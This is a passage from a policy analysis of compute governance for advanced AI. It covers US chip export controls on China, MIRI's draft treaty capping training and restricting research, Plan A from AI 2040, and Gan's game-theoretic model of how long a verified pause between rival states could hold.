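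Chinese-made chips add to the supply, though not yet on the scale of Nvidia's. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye rate each at about three-quarters of an H100. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because its chips would do less computing per gigabyte of memory.

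Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. But this may be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

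### What the shortage still limits

Even when the best Chinese models are only slightly behind the best American ones, the two countries can differ greatly in how much they can do with them. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. With nine times the chips, a country can run about nine times as many copies of an equally demanding model in its companies or armed forces, and it can also run more experiments.

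The second advantage should grow as AI systems take over more research, because those systems also need chips. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a developer with nine times a rival's experimental compute would improve its algorithms three times as fast if λ were 0.5 and both started with equally good methods. Copying would reduce this advantage but might not remove it, because if AI research became fast enough, a follower three months behind could be copying methods that the leader had already replaced.

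DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would have nearly tripled China's stock at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, or a tenth of the world total. Such a large effect suggests that the controls restrict what China can do.

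The limit on running models applies mainly to services that use Chinese companies' own chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. So Moonshot does not need to own enough chips for everyone who uses Kimi. A Chinese government that wanted millions of AI researchers working in secret could not rely on foreign clouds in the same way.

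China could also pool its chips, a possibility Parrack considers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably averaged less than 1.4 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025. A single Chinese project with 1.6 million would have had more, though its chips would have been of many types and other Chinese users would have had none.

### Denial without a threat

If China would otherwise have had 43% as much AI compute as the United States, in line with its data-centre capacity, instead of 14%, the controls have cut its compute to about a third. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is a delay of roughly six months. If growth were only threefold a year, the delay would be about a year. These are rough estimates, and the true delay could be much shorter or longer, because China might have bought fewer chips anyway, or the shortage might also have slowed its research.

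The controls have not kept any fixed level of AI capability out of China's reach for long. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched a score that no publicly available model had reached before September 2026. But the controls were never a complete blockade, because officials loosened them, smugglers got round them, and China kept the chips it already had. Sabotage that destroyed most of a country's chips at once could cause a sharper shortage than the controls did.

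Export controls also give China little reason to hold back, because they deny it chips whether or not it tries to build superintelligence. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state could keep its data centres if it stayed within the permitted limits. China's response to the controls is therefore better evidence of how a determined developer copes with scarcity than of whether a threat would persuade it to stop.

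American companies also kept releasing better models for Chinese developers to learn from. If a threat held every country back, the same chip shortage would probably delay developers longer than it has delayed those in China.

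## A treaty that caps training and restricts research

American export controls kept chips from China while American companies went on advancing the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would stop large-scale training everywhere, including in the United States. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. They want the halt to last until someone can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They fear that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

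They estimate that a narrower halt would gain little time. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years. The agreement therefore starts with the United States and China and relies on them to bring in nearly all other states.

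### What the draft forbids

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP and the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to modify an existing model. A run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

The cap is a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the cap, and training Covenant-72B took about half of it. People could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI compute, four of which would ban training above a set amount. MIRI's limit is the strictest of the four. One of the other three sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two set it at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose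 a low cap because nobody can say in advance how much compute makes a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s to be housed in a registered facility, where inspectors could confirm that it was running old models and not training new ones. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The limit is consistent with the training thresholds, since on fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

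An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work.

### Old chips and new ones

Saboteurs can only attack chips they have found. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, inspections and informants. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. According to an appendix, registering the smallest clusters is expected to take until the second year, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic.

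Even if only a small share of AI chips went missing, they could be enough for a large training run. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the speeds they assume, 100,000 of these chips gathered in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months, though a site that size would be hard to hide.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could not sell chips or chip-making machines to outsiders. The Council could also limit yearly production to stop countries stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement. These controls are feasible because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes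 the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty with China, so the draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's own chip factories are a harder problem, but they do not offer a solution.

Controlling the chip factories limits both rebuilding and dispersal. Unlike a threat to bomb the factories, it lets members keep buying chips. The draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them, to prevent better hardware from weakening the cap.

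The treaty would still leave existing chips in use. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that openly broke the agreement might then reach superintelligence quickly, whereas if governments had destroyed the chips and closed the factories, it might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. They accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI.

### Training on many unregistered clusters

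*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warned in July 2025 of "compute structuring", in which a developer arranges its hardware to stay below a regulatory limit. The first version of the MIRI draft prohibited this, but it would have been hard to detect. Someone could gather thousands of chips in small groups, each under the limit, and deny wrongdoing if inspectors found one group.

Robi Rahman, also of MIRI, simulated such networks and proposed a second limit, which the revised draft includes. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman explains that a cluster must now be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, even if it computes more slowly than they do. This limit matters for chips with more memory relative to their speed than an H100. In the simulation, secretly training a frontier-scale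 model costs nearly twice as much under this limit and needs five times as many sites.

Rahman's article overstates the case when it says that this closes the loophole. A month later, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommended several other countermeasures as well. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers reports the main result, that small unregistered clusters could together exceed every threshold in force or proposed. A run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than $4 billion of hardware, and the summary concludes that such costs would not prevent evasion. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, $4 billion buys 128,000 of them, less than 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. These results extrapolate from small published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so the true cost could be quite different.

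Breaking the cap itself would be far cheaper. Eight clusters just under the size limit could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months, for around $4 million, if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. The agreement's protection therefore comes mostly from the gap between 10²⁴ operations and whatever number would be dangerous.

MIRI's draft treaty relies on informants as well as hardware limits to detect a larger network. Technicians would have to visit the network's tens of thousands of sites, and the treaty offers asylum to informants and their families. This is a serious obstacle for a company, but less of one for a government that can staff the sites with its own security services. Even a secret state project, though, would employ many people who might fear what they were building.

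### Falling compute requirements

Like any fixed limit on compute, the cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. A year or two later, it would reach ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor those, and are not sure that governments could.

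The draft allows the thresholds to be lowered. The technical body would test models trained under the cap to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Because each reduction would make both countries give up a little more, and either could refuse, a treaty that needs a new reduction every year is more fragile than one whose limits stay the same.

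Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow algorithmic progress too. They worry about entirely new approaches that need far less compute than deep learning, and about sudden jumps like the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 had alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The draft treaty restricts research that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, greatly reduce the compute it needs, or make distributed training possible outside monitored sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and members could not fund, teach or publish anything banned.

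An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went further by covering any change to frontier methods that improved capability or efficiency, and all research into AI beyond machine learning. The newer wording leaves more ordinary science unrestricted but may allow small improvements, which can add up. Ten separate gains of 20% multiply to a sixfold gain, and most of the techniques that Gundlach and colleagues tested had modest effects. The list of approved methods would stop developers from using such gains in large runs at registered sites, but not at secret ones.

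Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative. If effort affects progress as experimental compute does in Whitfill and colleagues' model, with λ at 0.5, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its former rate with effort at 10%, and to a tenth with effort at 1%.

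The table shows how many years would then pass before a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could, in a hundred days, train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, or one as good as Grok 4.

| Progress in algorithms | Years to match a 10²⁴ run | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Threefold a year | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Threefold, slowed by cutting research effort to 10% | 5.7 | 24 |
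| Threefold, slowed by cutting research effort to 1% | 18 | 75 |

A secret network of clusters would shorten all of these times. The times would be longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, small training runs gain less from new methods than large ones. Nobody knows whether the dangerous level is near Grok 4's or far above it, but in this calculation restricting research at least triples the wait.

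*The Closing Window*, by the MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for "more than a few months". That timescale seems right only for the fastest estimates. With a sixtyfold annual gain, the small cluster would match a 10²⁴ run in about six months, but with a threefold gain it would take nearly two years. Still, at most of the measured rates, a cap without research limits would not last the decades the agreement's drafters have in mind.

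### Whether governments could verify the research limits

Research is the hardest activity to check under the agreement. The main argument that governments could still check it is that few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. Inspectors could interview such people, notice when they changed jobs, and reward anyone who reported a secret project. If a government recruited many of them for a hidden laboratory, someone might notice their absence.

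The number is much larger under a looser definition. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of the field. Most would probably obey the law, and ideas spread slowly when nobody can publish them or get funding for them. The limits could therefore end most open research but miss a small group determined to continue.

Such a group would not need much hardware. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that about half of the inventions behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s. That is half of what the agreement lets anyone own without registering. Scher describes clusters of eight H100s as effectively undetectable.

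However, small experiments are a poor guide to what works at scale, so a hidden group would struggle to tell which of its ideas mattered. If it tested them in a large run at a registered site, inspectors might notice the unfamiliar method. A group with a large secret cluster could run the tests there without inspection, so Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest challenge.

Inspections might not settle a suspicion either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member ever has. The MIRI draft allows up to twenty such inspections a year in each country, but the Council has to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. But a veto would look suspicious, and the draft expects each country's own intelligence services to do much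 of the verification.

A secret project needs both skilled people and chips, but if AI systems do the research, it will need only chips, as Scher observes. The small number of experts would then no longer make the restrictions easier to enforce. Governments can interview 5,000 people, but anyone with a model's weights can copy it. The memory limit doesn't help much, because even the largest open-weight models, at about a terabyte, fit on an unregistered cluster. A cluster that small could run only a few AI researchers at a time, which limits the damage until somebody combines many such clusters.

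Scher suggests preventing such models from existing, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Inspectors could also check which models registered chips are running. He adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people does. But none of these measures can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In August 2025, the agreement's drafters judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that AI agents did a good deal of their research work. If governments signed the same text now, the models left in circulation would be better at AI research than its drafters had assumed.

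Scher is still unsure how easy verification would be. The limits seem strong enough to slow AI research a great deal, at least while people still lead it, but not to rule out a government continuing in secret.

### Sanctions and force

The agreement still relies on threats against data centres. It authorises members to act against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Outside emergencies, they would begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

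Unlike Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the agreement would oblige states to keep their chips in large, known sites even after engineers no longer needed them there. As long as members complied, there would still be data centres to threaten. The red lines would also be numerical limits that inspectors could check, and a state would cross them long before AI systems began to build their own successors.

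Sanctions and a ban on chip sales might be enough against a small country that refuses to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says some countries might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway, and calls for a treaty that makes this difficult and costly. Against the United States or China, the threat of a strike has the same weakness as MAIM. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power might not keep that promise after its data centres were attacked. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so a Council member could presumably block a finding against itself.

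A country could also leave. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters, but a government that wanted to race would have good reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger measures that the draft does not include, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A switch would stop a country from racing without the need for an air strike, but each government would have to trust that nobody else, including hackers, could use it.

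### Which losses governments could reverse

The agreement assumes that governments can still control AI when they decide to. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take this ability away and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
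| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the great powers go to war |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need less training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive without human help |

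These are Barnett's judgements alone, supported by reasons rather than measurements. The pattern is still plausible. Everything in the last row is knowledge or software, which neither bombs nor export controls can take back, whereas enough money or will could solve most of the hardware and political problems.

Barnett also argues that nobody would recognise the point of no return in advance, because no one knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do. He recommends inexpensive steps now, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, and encouraging small users to rent them from cloud companies instead of buying them. These steps would keep a halt possible for a later government without committing anyone to one today.

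### Objections to the agreement

Restricting research raises civil liberties concerns, because governments would question scientists about their work, track their employment and punish them for some kinds of research. Scher warns that states could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government, but it is unsettled whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb might have tested the question, but the government dropped the case.

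Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon. For someone who doubts that it is coming, the treaty would bring a certain loss of freedom for an uncertain benefit, and an authoritarian member might welcome it as a justification for watching its scientists.

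The harm to science is also hard to estimate. The draft permits AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, self-driving cars and other specific uses, and allows some of them to be exempted from the cap. Its drafters hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". That may be optimistic, because better general methods often improve specialised tools too, and researchers would have to guess whether a project was permitted.

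The treaty could also hinder AI safety research, since researchers would lose the help that more capable models might provide and would be studying increasingly outdated ones. The drafters answer that models able to solve the hardest safety problems might already be too dangerous to trust, and that relying on them would be "an irresponsible gamble". The two sides disagree about how capable AI can safely become before development stops, and experience with today's models cannot settle that.

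Military sites are a more practical problem. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own clusters well above 16 H100s and do not want foreigners near them. If these clusters were exempt, they would be the obvious place for a secret project. Under the draft, they would have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Rivals can therefore open secret sites to each other when they think it worthwhile. But inspecting AI chips would reveal more than counting missiles does, because inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

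The treaty depends on governments wanting a halt, and its drafters say that the political will does not exist. MIRI argues that this is often true of a policy until a crisis or a shift in public opinion changes it. It proposes starting with a promise by the United States and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure lines between officials, warn each other of major training runs and test ways of verifying limits before agreeing to any. Arms control has often developed in stages like these. But frontier training would continue during the early stages, and each year would add better algorithms, more chips and more capable models for the final agreement to control.

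## A pause of several years and the time limit on it

MIRI's draft treaty would halt large training runs until someone can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026, recommends a shorter pause at a much higher level of capability. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose milestones the strike simulation used. It presents its recommendation, called Plan A, as a story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's launch post. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues put the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

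Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long such a pause could hold. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that a pause gets harder to enforce every month if countries keep installing chips. In Gan's main example, enforcement starts to cost more than the pause is worth after about 19 months.

### What Plan A would do

According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They first stop all new training runs and, after long negotiations, let companies resume under joint rules. Companies then improve their models slowly until 2035, when the best AI reaches the level of top human experts. Development stops there until 2040, or longer if researchers still don't know how to make superintelligence safe.

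During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring hardware would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

Plan A keeps a threat against data centres too. Countries deliberately enter what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which resembles MAIM in substance as well as name. The *Executive summary* describes it as a way of keeping AI progress reversible. Like MIRI's treaty, the agreement would confine training to declared sites, which would preserve the targets for this threat.

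### Algorithms in the open

Plan A treats algorithms very differently from MIRI's treaty, which would ban some research and its publication. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's central rule, which is roughly that everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. If a government dislikes what it sees, the governments discuss it and may agree to ban it.

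The plan does try to slow algorithmic progress. In an online discussion of the scenario with its authors, one participant notes that the plan is for most progress to come from more compute while governments deliberately hold back better algorithms (AI Futures Project). A company that has to publish its discoveries also has less to gain from making them, though it would still be first to use them.

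Another participant thinks this is far too weak. They argue that researchers who can talk freely will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make rules about giant data centres useless. This participant would make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge. One of the authors replied that such a rule would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and was open to it if governments ever had the will. A third person pointed out that secrecy does not solve the problem between the two governments, because if both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

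Who is right depends on how much of the progress requires scale. If new methods mostly help large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for methods introduced up to 2023, publishing them does little to help someone with a few racks of chips. It still helps a government that has a large hidden cluster, or one that decides to break the agreement using its declared clusters.

### How a follower catches up with a halted leader

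Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates the software engineering in AI research, to 1, where AI surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Writing *L* for the leader's capability and *B* for the follower's,

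follower's progress per month = own research + *δ* × (*L* − *B*)

Gan sets *δ* at 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Own research is

*a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*B*

where *a* is a starting speed and *t* is the number of months since the start. The factor with *t* in it reflects the growth of compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so the speed of research doubles once a year. The last factor makes research faster as the follower's own AI improves.

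A simpler version with a constant research speed shows why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months. Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader stops. Until then, the follower has kept pace by making one month's worth of progress each month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Dividing 0.8 by the six-month gap gives a *δ* of 13.3%.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap (months of progress) | Follower's progress per month |
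|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | almost 0 | 0.20 |

The follower slows down because there is less and less left to copy, and it has to do most of the final stretch by itself. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. Here *u* is 4, and the answer is 12.1 months.

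The twelve months is an input to Gan's model, not a finding. The AI Futures Project judged that the leading country would be four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan took a lead of six months from that range and chose *a* and *δ* so that the model would reproduce both numbers. The model then implies that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. In the constant-speed version, with the same catch-up time, a lead of four months would imply 94% and a lead of eight months 58%. Nobody has measured this share directly.

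### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to notice and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. It has twelve months to do so if the cheating begins on the first day of the pause.

While both countries comply with the pause, neither's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips. A follower that starts cheating after one year can do its own research twice as fast as on the first day, and after two years four times as fast, so it catches up sooner. In the simple version above, doing its own research four times as fast cuts the catch-up time from twelve months to about five. In Gan's full model, catching up takes 8.61 months if the cheating starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

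A rule that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. Gan's example is an inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating. That is fast enough at the start, but if the follower begins cheating in month twelve, it will have overtaken the leader by the time the cheating is discovered.

The leader can compensate by monitoring more intensively, which costs money. To work out how much monitoring is worth paying for, Gan assigns each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

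- 3.2 for a country that cheats without an answer from its rival
- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

A country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race resumes. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Keeping the chance at 32% takes more monitoring as the time available to catch a cheater gets shorter. Gan puts each country's cost of monitoring at 27 for every expected discovery per month.

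| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Cost of monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

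A 32% chance of being caught is a low standard, because a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. The agreement therefore depends on neither country wanting to cheat. If a government insisted on a 90% chance of catching its rival in time, monitoring would cost about 5.2 on the first day, more than three times what the pause is worth in Gan's example.

### What moves the date

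Gan reruns the example with different inputs, always for a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
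| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The example stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the leader will restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable, although it does not slow a cheat down. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. A country with more to lose from the end of the pause will pay more for inspectors and be less tempted to cheat.

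For a pause between great powers, the most important case is a follower with as much compute as the leader. If it starts six months behind, as in the main example, it catches up in 4.4 months, because it can do the work itself and does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in that example. The agreement could not begin at the original price of monitoring, but it could at half that price.

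The follower in the main example has only 1.7% of the leader's compute, by Gan's estimate, and at equal capability its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. China has about a seventh of the United States' compute. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so China's research would run at about 38% of the American speed. Gan puts the last worthwhile month at 8.0 for a follower at 27% of the leader's speed and at 2.5 for one at 42%, so the figure for a follower with China's share of compute would fall between those two. The limit of 18.9 months therefore looks too long for the rivalry that Plan A is about.

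### Assumptions and results

Gan proves that, whatever numbers are chosen, the catch-up time falls towards zero if capability stands still while compute keeps growing and more compute makes research faster. Every agreement of this kind therefore has a date after which a fixed standard of monitoring is no longer enough.

The date comes from inputs that Gan describes as illustrative. The lead, the catch-up time and the 18-month climb are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Compute growth and its effect on research are assumptions. The figures for how much governments value survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost of 27 does not correspond to a dollar amount. Doubling the climb to 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1, but changing compute growth or the monitoring cost moves it a lot.

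Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats falls behind for a while, then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who gets there first, this follower has no reason to cheat. It would have a reason only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance because it could use its better AI for weapons or cyberattacks.

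Fear of AI gives governments a reason to pause, but enough of it also makes their threat to resume development less credible. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the example, but 80% in Gan's own simulation, which is based on the AI Futures Project's figures. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made restarting safe enough, and cooperation is worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

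### Freezing compute, and algorithms that improve in secret

In Gan's model, if countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, a follower that cheated in the fifth year would need the same twelve months as one that cheated on the first day. Chip factories are few and relatively easy to watch, so halting chip growth may be one of the more practical ways to lengthen a pause. Plan A, by contrast, relies on growing compute for most of the progress it allows.

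In the discussion of *AI 2040*, someone from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario for months, proposes a variant in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms improve. They think this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The author who replies ranks it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

Gan's model has no separate term for algorithms, so it doesn't cover a follower that secretly improves its methods. Better algorithms can be treated roughly as extra compute. Compute in the model grows fourfold a year, so if secret research also tripled efficiency each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. That is close to Gan's fast case, in which compute doubles every three months and the limit falls to month 10.9.

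If chips were frozen but efficiency kept tripling in secret, the limit would come after about two years, only a few months later than in the main example. Freezing chips therefore does little good if algorithms keep improving at their old pace, but they would probably improve more slowly, because a hidden group would have fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. If legal limits on research cut progress to a third of its old rate, as in one of the cases considered for MIRI's treaty, the limit would come after about five and a half years, just long enough to cover Plan A's pause. These estimates assume that every gain in efficiency speeds up the follower's research as much as extra chips would, which is probably too pessimistic for small clusters.

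Because research under Plan A is public, it is harder to hide a large group of scientists, and other governments can see what a new method could do. But a country that is preparing to cheat can also use every published improvement.

### Five years against the clock

Plan A's pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If Gan's equation is continued to the end of the fifth year, when the follower could do its own research 32 times as fast as at the start, the follower would need about a month to catch up. The agreement would stay worthwhile until then only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. At half the cost Gan assumes, it would stay worthwhile for about three years.

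Monitoring might be affordable, given the estimate that it adds at most 1% to the cost of a new data centre. A fast response would be harder to achieve. If a government took two months to confirm a violation and restart training, then from about the fourth year of the pause the follower would catch up before the leader could respond, however good the inspectors were.

The comparison is not exact, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate software engineering and Plan A's begins when AI outperforms top experts. In Gan's model, the same chips do research about ten times as fast at that higher level, so anyone who cheated might make progress faster than these figures suggest. Plan A would also make all research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, which would leave few countries with a lead to protect.

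Gan considers such a case, in which the two countries have equal capability and equal compute. Cheating puts one of them ahead at once, so whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress that a full-speed project makes in its first twelve months, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4. Gan's formula gives a response time of twelve months at the start, just under four months after two years, and about 16 days after five years.

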